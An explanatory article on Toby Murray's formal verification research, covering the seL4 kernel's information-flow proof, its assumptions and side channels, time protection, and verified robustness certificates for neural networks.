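# Toby Murray on what formal verification can and cannot guarantee for AI systems

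## Who is Toby Murray, and what did the seL4 proof establish?

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, led a team that in 2013 completed a security proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proof is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Such a proof covers only that requirement and only the system as modelled. For neural networks and other learned models, researchers have so far proved only narrow properties.

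### Career and published work

Murray earned a first degree at the University of Adelaide and worked from 2002 to 2006 for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, an Australian government research agency, according to Startup Daily's author biography, *Toby Murray*. Oxford awarded Murray a doctorate in computer science in 2011. By then Murray had joined NICTA, the government-funded research centre in Sydney where the seL4 work took place, and moved to the University of Melbourne in May 2016, according to the university's staff page (2024). Murray now also directs the Defence Science Institute, which receives state and Commonwealth government funding. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) disclosed current funding from the Department of Defence and past funding from Google and Facebook.

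Murray became interested in proof while working in defence. As an undergraduate, Murray had thought the mathematical side of software development "boring and useless" (*Using maths to prove computer security*, Murray 2021). A run of cases in the 1990s and early 2000s changed that opinion, as mathematical methods exposed flaws in systems that everyone had believed secure.

The University of Melbourne's *Prof Toby Murray* profile lists 80 scholarly works and the 2022 Software System Award from the ACM, a professional body for computing. Murray's publications are mostly technical: proofs about kernels and concurrent programs, tools that search code for leaks, and a 2025 paper on a verified checker for neural networks. Murray has also written a few short articles for general readers, on events such as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic described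 in November 2025. Murray appears to have published nothing on "guaranteed safe AI", the family of proposals to prove that an AI system's actions stay safe, so anything the seL4 work implies for those proposals is an inference from the technical papers.

### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

Testing checks a program only on chosen inputs, and an attacker may need just one that nobody tried. A proof covers all inputs, but unlike testing, it requires a specification and a model. The specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. The model describes the machine, and is needed because mathematics can't be applied to the machine itself. This simplification appeals to Murray because "we can distil security problems down to the critical details".

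Proofs about real software run to tens of thousands of lines, far more than human referees could check reliably. Verification teams therefore write them in a formal language and have a program check every step. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that passes each derivation through a small trusted core. A bug in that core could in principle let a false step through, but anyone can export the finished proof and run it through small, independently written checkers, so the team regards logical error as "a non-issue in practice".

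### The kernel and its attackers

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and controls which memory each program can access. Every protection in the software above it depends on it. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it provides only a few basic mechanisms (threads, address spaces, messages between programs, interrupt delivery, access control) and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Programs access objects through capabilities, which are tokens stored by the kernel that combine a reference to an object with a set of rights over it. A program cannot make up a capability the way it can make up an address, and without the necessary capability it cannot use the object at all.

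Engineers might use seL4 to run secret and public work on one computer. The first program to start holds complete authority. It divides the machine into partitions, gives each one its capabilities, sets up any communication channels the design requires, and then destroys itself. The security theorem applies from that point on.

*seL4*, which Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2013, proves that the kernel's C code lets information pass between partitions only as the configured policy allows. Their threat model assumes that all the software in all the partitions is hostile and works together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system. The attacker lacks only the contents of the other partitions.

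### Noninterference

The team had to define "no leak" exactly. Noninterference defines it by comparing two runs of the same system that differ only in a secret. If an observer with no right to the secret sees the same thing in both runs, whatever the secret was, the observer has learned nothing about it.

For seL4 the comparison goes as follows. Call the two starting states *s* and *t*, and the observing partition *p*. Let *sources(n, s, p)* stand for the partitions that the policy permits to send information to *p* over the next *n* steps, *p* itself included. The theorem is then, for every *n*, every *p* and every pair of states the system can reach:

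*If s and t agree on the scheduler's state and on everything that the partitions in sources(n, s, p) can read, then after n steps p finds the same contents in both runs.*

The set of permitted senders has to allow for intermediaries. The conference slides for *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) show a machine with partitions for the internet, a malware filter, auditing and work. The machine's owner might want internet data to reach the work partition only through the filter. Under the definition above, the internet partition then counts as a permitted source for the work partition only over sequences of steps in which the filter runs in between. This is called intransitive noninterference, because permission to send from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to send directly from A to C.

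The theorem rules out leaks like the one in this hypothetical kernel, which serves every partition's memory requests from one common pool. Partition A holds a secret bit, and the policy forbids A to send anything to partition B. A's software requests memory until the pool is empty if the bit is 1, and requests nothing if it is 0. B's software then requests a page, and the request succeeds only if the bit is 0. B's contents are identical at the start of both runs but differ at the end, so A has sent B one bit despite the policy. A could send B a whole document by repeating the process.

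Noninterference could not be proved for that kernel. In seL4, a program can create a new object only out of unallocated memory for which it holds a capability, and each partition has its own supply. B's request therefore has the same result in both runs, whatever A has done.

The proof also revealed a real leak of this type in the way seL4 deletes objects. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears. When one partition deletes a capability, the effect therefore depends on whether another partition still holds one to the same object, and that difference is observable. Nobody had explicitly considered this as a possible channel before, including people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team added a condition on the setup that the first program must place a spare copy of every boundary-crossing capability in a container that no partition can reach, so that the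 last copy never disappears. They then had to prove that this condition closed the leak.

### How the proof works

Nobody can check every pair of runs, so Murray and colleagues proved a condition on a single step of execution, which they had earlier shown to be equivalent to the property over whole runs. For a given observer *p*, the proof has separate cases depending on which partition is running.

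If the policy forbids the running partition from sending to *p*, the step must leave *p* unchanged. Thomas Sewell and colleagues had already proved this in 2011 with their integrity theorem for seL4, under which a running program can change only what its capabilities allow. The scheduler needed a short, separate argument.

Most of the work went into the remaining case, where the running partition is allowed to send to *p* and the team had to show that *p* learns nothing else. For each system call, they showed that the kernel reads only state that it may reveal to the caller. For a switch between partitions, they showed that the processor's registers and a page of memory shared by all threads hold no information from the partition that has just stopped. One of the hardest proofs concerned one-way messages. The kernel has to look at the state of the receiving end to deliver such a message,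 so the team had to go through every possible state and show that the sender sees the same result each time.

All of this reasoning concerned the abstract specification, which describes the kernel's behaviour in 4,970 lines of Isabelle/HOL, and not the C code. The specification models the kernel as a state machine whose transitions are events such as a system call, an interrupt or an ordinary instruction in a user program. An earlier proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished in 2009, linked the specification to the 8,830 lines of C. They showed that the C code refines the specification, meaning that from any starting state, and for any sequence of events, the C code can do only what the specification permits.

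Refinement carries many properties from a specification down to its implementation, but confidentiality, as usually formulated, can be lost. The talk gave a two-line example. Suppose a specification requires a program to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A program that copies a secret bit into the public variable satisfies this specification, because the bit is always 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret. The leak is possible because the specification leaves the choice of value open, so an implementer can base it on a secret.

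Murray and colleagues therefore used a version of noninterference under which the specification cannot leave open any choice whose outcome a user program can see. The existing seL4 specification left such choices open in several places, where the C code made visible decisions based on memory that the specification did not describe. The team rewrote those parts to specify the decisions, then repaired the older proofs to match. The last step then took one line. The specification satisfies noninterference, the C code refines the specification, and refinement preserves this version of noninterference, so the C code satisfies it too. The theorem also covers the C kernel's raw memory, to the extent that the kernel ever reads it, although the specification does not include that memory.

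### Size, effort and restrictions

The information-flow proof is the third of three that build on one another.

| Proof | Year | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The C code refines the specification | 2009 | about 150,000 | about 25 person-years |
| Integrity | 2011 | 10,149 | about 10 person-months |
| Information-flow security | 2013 | 27,756 | about 51 person-months |

The team spread the 51 person-months over 21 calendar months, spending about 26 person-months on the security proof itself, about 23 on removing open choices from the specification and about 2 on a new scheduler. They estimated that working on the specification took roughly a tenth of the effort that working directly on the C code would have taken. The talk ended with the claim that "security proofs of small operating system kernel implementations are practical". That is fair for the third proof alone, but that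 proof relied heavily on the earlier 25 person-years of work.

The theorem holds only for certain configurations, and the conditions are strict enough to shape what an engineer can build:

- The machine has a single processor core, and partitions take turns on a fixed schedule with time slices of fixed length. No partition can influence the choice of which one runs next, though it can delay the switch by making a system call just before its own slice ends. Every partition may know the schedule, so the theorem does not hide the fact that other partitions exist or have had their turn.
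- The only interrupt in use is the timer's. seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so device drivers must keep checking their devices instead of waiting for a signal.
- Devices may not write to memory directly, bypassing the processor.
- The channels between partitions stay as they were at startup, because taking a channel down would itself send a signal in both directions.

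Commercial kernels of the same type commonly impose similar limits. Almost everything else remains available within a partition, including dynamic memory allocation, and a partition can run an adapted version of Linux with its applications. The theorem does not cover timing channels, in which an observer measures how long something takes, and the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct.

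The new scheduler was the only substantial change to the C code. Apart from that, Murray and colleagues wrote, their proof "makes seL4 no more secure than it was to begin with". It provided evidence and an exact list of the conditions that an evaluator of a finished system has to check. The work has continued since, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* puts the proofs at nearly a million lines. On two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, they now cover the executable code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there. A proof for multi-core machines is still under way.

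### Why it was possible

Size mattered most, because the three proofs come to about 188,000 lines, or 21 for each of the kernel's roughly 9,000 lines of C, and took roughly 30 person-years. If effort grew only in proportion to size, a program a hundred times larger would take thousands of person-years. Other teams, including the developers of the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B, had reduced the effort by proving things about a hand-written model of their kernel and arguing informally that the code matched it. With that approach, a mistake in the code could invalidate the result without anybody noticing.

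It also helped that people had designed seL4, and had done so with verification in mind. The kernel offers a known list of system calls, each with an intended effect that its developers could write down, and its code stays the same while it runs. When a feature obstructed the proof, the team could find out why and address the problem. They replaced the scheduler, ruled out device interrupts and froze the channels. These changes created more work, since altering the specification meant re-establishing proofs that other people had already finished.

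The team formalized "no leak" as a statement that certain parts of memory are equal in two runs. They expressed the policy as a diagram of arrows between partitions, which they computed from the access rights. The theorem does not depend on what the information means or on what anyone might do with it. Attempts at verified kernels go back to the late 1970s, but even with a requirement this well defined, some thirty years passed before anyone proved it for the code of a general-purpose kernel.

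## Why can a program that is proved secure still fail?

A proof covers only a model, and only evidence from the real world can show whether a real computer behaves like that model. In *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018), Murray and van Oorschot, who works on computer security at Carleton University in Canada, examined what this means for people who rely on verified software. They accepted that proofs can improve security, but thought the field had no good way to tell how much a given proof contributes.

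### What a security proof covers

"Secure" can mean that a system withstands the attacks people make on it, every possible attack, or every attack possible for someone with specified capabilities. Verification experts usually mean the third, while people outside the field tend to think it means the second. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why the proofs do not guarantee this.

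A theorem follows from axioms, so no event in the world can refute it, but the claim that a particular computer is secure is empirical, and a new experiment may overturn it. For example, formal models generally assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. In a rowhammer attack, a program flips bits in cells that it never writes to. A successful attack of this kind can therefore compromise a verified system even though the theorem about it is still true.

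Murray and van Oorschot distinguished several kinds of assumption. Operators control some, such as whether device interrupts are off. Others are about the attacker, such as that the attacker cannot measure time, or about the hardware, chiefly that it works as documented. They wanted the attacker assumptions kept separate because a verification team can always make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

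They compared all this to the fine print of an insurance policy. Non-experts cannot check it, and even experts find it hard to check. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them it took about a week's work to understand the main seL4 correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

Some assumptions go unlisted because they are buried in the model. Narges Khakpour and colleagues proved in 2013 that ARMv7 processors isolate programs from one another, using a model of about 7,000 lines. ARM's manual says the results of certain instructions are unknown and can vary over time, but the model represents them all by one fixed constant. Someone could therefore prove in the model that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which may not be true on a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot thought the mismatch probably did no harm to the isolation proofs, but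 it could make the model useless for proving other theorems.

### Benefits and side effects

A proof's most direct benefit to an end user is a guarantee that holds under certain conditions. Proving also forces people to study a system closely, which often exposes flaws, such as the leak through deleted capabilities in seL4. Even an unfinished proof can expose flaws, though it guarantees nothing. A proof can also help vendors sell a product, pass a certification scheme or limit their liability, whether or not anyone has read the assumptions.

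Murray and van Oorschot weighed these benefits against the side effects of a proof, meaning the code changes and deployment restrictions it brings about. Some of these stop real attacks. Others only make the proof possible, but still slow the program or remove features, even on machines where one of the proof's assumptions is false and its guarantee no longer holds. A change can also introduce a vulnerability that the proof does not cover. For example, the new scheduler in seL4 may have created timing channels.

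The seL4 theorem assumes that device interrupts are off, so if the builders of a system turn them on, it no longer guarantees anything, even about memory. This is true even when interrupts would pose little danger, as when the builders trust everyone who wrote the system's components and worry only about accidental leaks through memory. A version of the theorem without the assumption about interrupts may well be provable, but nobody had proved one.

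Their other example was WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to it so that they could analyse its two phases separately with standard techniques. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the added message stopped a real attack or only helped the proof. The theorem applied only to the modified protocol, which had a slower handshake and was not implemented by any existing software.

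Murray and van Oorschot framed their recommendations as questions for the field, including how to measure how many proof-driven changes stop real attacks and how much a proof is still worth when one of its assumptions fails. They also wanted labels on verified software that explain the proof's caveats, and methods for tracking whether the assumptions hold in practice. They noted that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to do that tracking.

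A program that is proved secure can still fail because the specification omits something people care about, because the model omits something the machine does, or because the deployed system breaks an assumption of the proof. Operating systems provide examples of each.

### When the specification omits something

*The Proof*, an archived Trustworthy Systems explanation by the seL4 researchers, says that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If seL4's abstract specification described a system call wrongly, the C code could reproduce the mistake and the 2009 proof would still hold.

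Programmers who build on seL4 work from an English reference manual, not the Isabelle specification, and nobody has yet proved that the specification delivers what the manual leads them to expect. Sison (2026) called this the kernel–userland gap in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. For example, when a program makes a call to wait for a signal, the programmer expects that when the call returns, the signal has arrived and nothing else visible to the program has changed. Proving this is awkward because a different program has to send the signal, and any number of unrelated events may happen while the first program waits. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had proved such a property for a call that waits on another program. In July 2026, seventeen years after the original theorem, the proofs for some cases were almost complete.

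### When the model omits something the machine does

Murray and colleagues warned in their 2013 paper that the information-flow proof could miss a leak through processor registers that the kernel never reads, for example if somebody moved seL4 to a new processor and forgot to clear its extra registers. Within a month of writing this, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the ARMv6 processor for which the team had verified seL4. The processor keeps a record that supports a pair of instructions for exclusive access to memory. The kernel did not clear this record when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The model left the record out because the kernel never used it. The team then searched for similar gaps by proving a confidentiality property over a much more detailed model of the processor.

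Spectre, which became public in January 2018, surprised far more people. A program might read an array entry only after checking that the index is within range. Many modern processors guess the outcome of the check and start the read early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the result, but the read has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Before 2018, someone could have proved, using a model that looked reasonable, that the program never touches those parts of the cache.

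A change in the cache matters because another program can detect it by measuring time. Take a hypothetical cache with 64 slots, shared by program A, which holds a secret number between 0 and 63, and program B, which should not learn it:

1. B reads enough of its own memory to fill all 64 slots.
2. A runs and looks up an entry in a table, using the secret as the position. The entry goes into the slot with that number and pushes out B's data.
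3. B reads its own memory again and times each access. One access is slow, and its slot number is the secret.

B has learned six bits without ever reading A's memory. This technique, called prime-and-probe, works even if the kernel enforces every memory permission. The noninterference proof for seL4 does not rule it out, because the model includes neither the cache nor a clock. *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's own list of assumptions, includes one that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can leak, followed by the comment "We know this not to be the case". Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the seL4 proofs, relied on the same assumptions when it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August.

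### Proving the absence of timing channels

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) argues that proofs about timing do not need the exact duration of each instruction. Such proofs had long looked hopeless because that duration depends on hardware details that manufacturers do not publish. One program can learn about another through timing only if they share hardware whose state the other can change, so the kernel can prevent the leak by removing the sharing.

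They relied on a design that Qian Ge and colleagues had built into an experimental version of seL4 and described in *Time Protection* (2018). The kernel divides the large caches between partitions, which it can do because the physical address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it. The small caches inside the processor core cannot be divided this way, so the kernel flushes them, or resets them to a fixed state, whenever it switches partitions. A flush takes longer if the previous program has modified more data, so its duration would reveal something about that program. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, because even shared code leaves traces in a cache.

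For the proof, Heiser and colleagues proposed treating the clock as one more piece of state. Each step advances the clock from *t* to *t + f(m)*, where *m* is the hardware state that affects the running program's speed. The proof works for any fixed function *f*. If dividing and flushing make *m* the same whenever B executes in two runs that differ only in A's secret, then *f(m)* is also the same, and B's clock shows the same times. Padding covers the switches between partitions. This reduces the timing problem to one about equal states in two runs, which the seL4 team already knew how to handle.

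The argument holds only if the hardware lets the kernel divide or flush everything that affects speed. "We are clearly at the mercy of processor manufacturers here!" the authors wrote. They left out power consumption, temperature, sound, and contention between cores for shared connections. They concluded that partitions must never run simultaneously on the same core.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), which Murray co-wrote, turned the proposal into a conditional theorem in Isabelle/HOL. If a kernel satisfies a suitable confidentiality property, stays within the running partition's addresses and switches partitions correctly, then no secret reaches any hardware state that the running partition can observe. Because processors reorder memory accesses, the exact sequence can't be known, so the proof covers every possible sequence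 within the set of addresses that the kernel might touch.

The formal work exposed a flaw in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues tried to put the cache into a known state by reading the kernel's shared data into it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this is unreliable without knowing the cache's rule for discarding old data, which manufacturers seldom disclose. They also tested the separate kernel copies on a RISC-V processor with a new flush instruction. An attack through the kernel's code carried about 0.0096 bits with a shared kernel and 0.0001 bits with separate copies, the latter no more than sampling error alone would produce.

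Parts of the proof are still missing. The 2023 theorem covers only a single core and partitions that never communicate, and the team had not connected it to the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, work stopped when the funding ran out and resumed in 2025. The original plan to record touched addresses in the specification then proved too disruptive, because it broke at least 685 steps in existing proofs, as Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026). The team now fixes the permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside them. In September 2026 they were still working on that proof for the abstract specification, and the C code and communication between partitions were to follow.

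Communication is hard to secure because even a one-way channel can leak information back to the sender. If A is allowed to send data to B through shared memory, B's reads change the cache, and A can detect the change by timing memory accesses. Copying the data between separate buffers prevents this but adds roughly 19–34% overhead per page of memory.

### When the deployed system breaks an assumption

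The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that caches are handled correctly. If an engineer attaches a device that writes directly to memory without verifying its driver, the theorem no longer applies, however sound the kernel is.

An assumption can also be false from the start. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, from July, describe a critical flaw in every previous version for 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by removing a page of memory from use and then asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it, because the kernel did not check whether the page was still in use. The proof had assumed that cache maintenance was correct. The same release fixed the kernel's mishandling of a register when switching between programs,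 a flaw much like the one Lyons had found over a decade earlier.

The deployed kernel often isn't the verified one. The 2026 release also fixed a flaw in virtual machines on x86 processors, a configuration nobody had verified. The flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code with the kernel's full authority. The notes from seL4 (2024) and seL4 (2025) likewise describe crashes in unverified configurations. A customer who hears only that a product "runs on seL4" cannot tell whether the proofs apply.

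### A proof as one premise of an assurance argument

Even with these exceptions, seL4's correctness proof guarantees a great deal about the code it covers. Under its assumptions, the proof rules out buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), null-pointer errors, memory leaks and other classes of mistake that attackers exploit in C programs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated search of the Linux kernel, which is unverified, had validated 948 flaws through which a user could gain extra privileges. Many dangerous mistakes can therefore survive in a kernel that experts have reviewed and tested for decades, though the number does not measure the effect of proof alone, because Linux is vastly larger than seL4 and does far more.

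Every form of assurance has conditions. Testing a program with many random inputs, for example, rules out memory errors only if the program never enters a state in use that it did not enter during the tests, and any complicated program almost certainly will. A proof instead depends on a list of assumptions that people can check one by one. The 2026 flaws in verified configurations were both in areas that the proofs had assumed to be correct, where an evaluator would have been told to look. But the flaws remained there for years, so someone has to actually check the assumptions.

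An assurance argument is a structured case, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in use. The proof supplies one premise. For a computer that keeps secret and public work in separate seL4 partitions, the argument might run as follows:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the model, the C code passes information only as the policy allows | Machine-checked proof |
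| The executable does what the C code does | Automated proof on some processors; elsewhere, testing and trust in the compiler |
| The assembly, startup and cache-handling code is correct | Expert review and testing |
| The processor behaves like the model | Experiments comparing the model with real chips |
| The machine's setup meets the theorem's conditions | Inspection of the configuration and attached devices |
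| Attackers cannot learn secrets through timing | Measurements on the actual hardware |
| The policy is the one the owner needs | Judgement, and discussion with the people who use the machine |

The conclusion of a proof can be no more certain than the premises that rest on testing and judgement. However, one false premise does not necessarily remove every protection. The cache-maintenance flaw let a program crash the machine, but the release notes mention no leak of secrets through it. Murray and van Oorschot left open in 2018 how much protection survives a given failure, and for now evaluators have to work it out case by case.

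## What can be proved about a neural network?

As a program, a neural network that recognises handwritten digits is much simpler than a kernel. It multiplies a list of pixel values by a table of numbers called weights, replaces negative results with zero, and repeats this with a new table for each layer. The last layer produces a score for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. A team could verify the code for these steps much as the seL4 team verified theirs, but that would show only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Whether the answers are any good depends on the weights. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these by adjusting them until the network fits a large set of examples. Even a small digit classifier can have over 200,000 weights.

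Writing the specification is a bigger obstacle. To prove that a network classifies digits correctly, someone would need, for example, a formula over 784 pixel values that is true of exactly the pictures that show a 7. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it instead of the network. Honesty is even harder to specify, because the formula would have to connect a sentence both to the facts and to whatever the system internally represents as true.

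Noninterference only compares two runs of the same system, so the seL4 team never had to define what a secret means. Researchers have found a property of neural networks with a similar form. It requires a network to give the same answer to two inputs that are close together, so nobody has to state the right answer.

### Certified robustness

A slight change to a picture can make a network change its answer, and attackers can search for such changes. Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input below a given size can change the network's answer. The size is usually the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. In a 784-pixel picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.3 could alter one pixel by 0.3, or every pixel by about 0.011.

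Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, described a program that issues such certificates, based on a 2021 design by Klas Leino and colleagues. It uses Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, and here the function is the difference between two of the network's scores. Let *j* be the class with the highest score, *ε* the size of the change, and *L(i, j)* the bound on the difference between the scores for *i* and *j*. The certifier approves the answer if, for every other class *i*:

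*score(j) − score(i) > ε × L(i, j)*

Suppose a network scores a picture 7.0 for "3" and 4.0 for "8", with a bound of 10. The 3 leads by 3.0. A change of size 0.2 can reduce that lead by at most 2.0, so the 3 stays ahead, as it does for any change smaller than 0.3. The certifier then checks the other digits. If "5" scores 5.0 with a bound of 4, the 3 leads it by 2.0 and stays ahead for any change smaller than 0.5. The limit is therefore 0.3, which comes from the 8 even though the 5 has the higher score.

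This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the picture really shows an 8, the network is wrong but the certificate is still valid, and it guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on every picture less than 0.3 away. An answer that fails the test may still be robust, because the bound is a worst case over all possible inputs.

### Computing a bound that is never too low

The certifier derives the bound from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which this can stretch the distance between two inputs. Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases a distance, so the certifier multiplies the operator norms of all the layers except the last. The last layer has one row of weights per class, so the certifier subtracts one class's row from the other's and multiplies the product of the norms by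 the length of the difference. If two layers have norms of 2 and 2.5 and the difference between the rows has length 2, the bound is 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10. The bound holds for every input, so the certifier computes it only once per network.

Operator norms have to be approximated, and the usual method, power iteration, can give an unsafe answer. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix until it points in the direction that the matrix stretches most, and then measures the stretch. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the true bound in the example is 10 and the estimate is 9, the certifier will approve changes of up to 0.33, although a change of 0.31 might reverse the answer. The method may also fail to converge if the random vector starts at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch.

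Tobler and colleagues used a newer method, Gram iteration, which starts with an overestimate of the operator norm and reduces it. The first estimate is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the operator norm. But it can be much larger. A 128-by-128 matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has an operator norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 11.3. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the operator norm, so the program can multiply them, take the Frobenius norm of the product and then take the square root. For this matrix, one round lowers the bound to 3.4, and 11 rounds lower it to about 1.001. The program cuts off long decimals and adds a limit on the resulting error, so the bound is never smaller than the operator norm.

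### Flaws in the earlier certifier

Leino's team had published an implementation of their design, and Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The first was a bug in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant to the length of each vector, which made the estimates far too low for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which hardly changes the true bounds. According to the old certifier, 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the team found a change no larger than 1.58 that altered the answer. Someone could publish such a model online and mislead anyone who checked it with the old certifier.

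The second was a mistake in handling ties. If all the scores were equal, the code certified that no change to the input, however large, would alter the answer, although even the slightest change can alter it when the scores are tied. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces a tie.

The third came from rounding. With extremely small weights, the computed bounds were rounded to zero, and the old certifier approved everything. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two as bugs but regarded the third as an inevitable result of the code's arithmetic.

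### What the team verified, and how well it worked

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier. Programmers state what each procedure requires and guarantees, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. The team proved that the computed bounds are never lower than the true ones, and that any answer the certifier approves is robust as defined above. The proof takes some textbook mathematics as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms that Gram iteration depends on.

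They verified a checking program once, without proving anything about a particular network. Many other tools analyze the network itself symbolically, and the computation they need grows quickly with its size. The Dafny proof covers a network of any size, provided it is the right type, though computing the bounds takes longer for a larger one.

The team tested the certifier on three standard sets of 10,000 test images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained the networks with Leino's method, which favours robust answers.

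| Test images | Correct | Size of change | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

After that, certifying an answer took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. For MNIST, the certificates were also close to the best possible, because attacks on the network showed that at most about 97.5% of its answers were robust.

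The difference between the two "certified" columns is the share of answers that were certified but wrong. There were only 34 such answers for MNIST but 1,017 for CIFAR-10, where they made up more than one in five of the certified answers. The changes to the images are also tiny. For CIFAR-10, a change of size 0.141 spread evenly over the picture alters each colour value by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

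The certifier handles only networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and it doesn't support bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. These limits matter for harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where other researchers had correctly classified and certified 78.1% of images using more advanced networks and unverified certifiers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

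The Dafny proof describes a network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The certifier does its own calculations in exact fractions, but the proof leaves out the rounding inside the network, much as the seL4 proof left out the cache.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that the bounds don't leave enough room to absorb the rounding errors, even though they are worst cases. For each of the three networks, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that refuted a certificate when the network ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The inputs in each pair differed by at most about 0.000002. Murray also searched the real test images for failures at the sizes in the table and found none.

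Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might, by adding a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it out in the final layer. With real numbers this makes almost no difference. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers close to a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.30 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of its answers. Murray refuted 24 of these certificates with ordinary-looking images at the standard size of 0.3. He also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, almost 8% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. A more thorough search might find more.

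Raising the Lipschitz bound wouldn't solve this. Rounding can shift the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so for the network as it actually runs, there is no limit on the change in score per unit of distance. Murray kept the bound for real numbers and subtracted a separate allowance for rounding:

*score(j) − score(i) − ε × L(i, j) − (E₁ + E₂) > 0*

Here *E₁* is an upper bound on the rounding error at the original input, and *E₂* is an upper bound on the rounding error at every input within distance *ε*. In the earlier example, a change of size 0.29 can reduce the lead of 3.0 by up to 2.9, so the certificate is valid only if *E₁* + *E₂* is less than 0.1.

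The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also lowered the certified share, slightly for MNIST (from 95.74% to 95.50%) but sharply for CIFAR-10 (from 46.12% to 18.90%). Running the network at higher precision before deployment and measuring the actual errors raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. The method certified nothing for networks running in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are much larger. Murray also found a safe way to compute the operator norms in floating point, which cut the preparation time for CIFAR-10 from many hours to about 20 seconds.

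Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, but wrote the certifier in about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. A bug like those in Leino's code could therefore still produce a false certificate, although Murray checked that the part of the program based on real arithmetic gave the same results as the Dafny version. Murray developed the ideas, proofs and code with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally checked that the Rocq definitions, axioms and theorem statements meant what they should.

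### Language models

The distance between two pictures is a rough guide to whether they show the same thing. Distance is less reliable for sentences, since adding the word "not" changes very little text but reverses the meaning. Researchers have mostly had to choose other properties to prove about language models.

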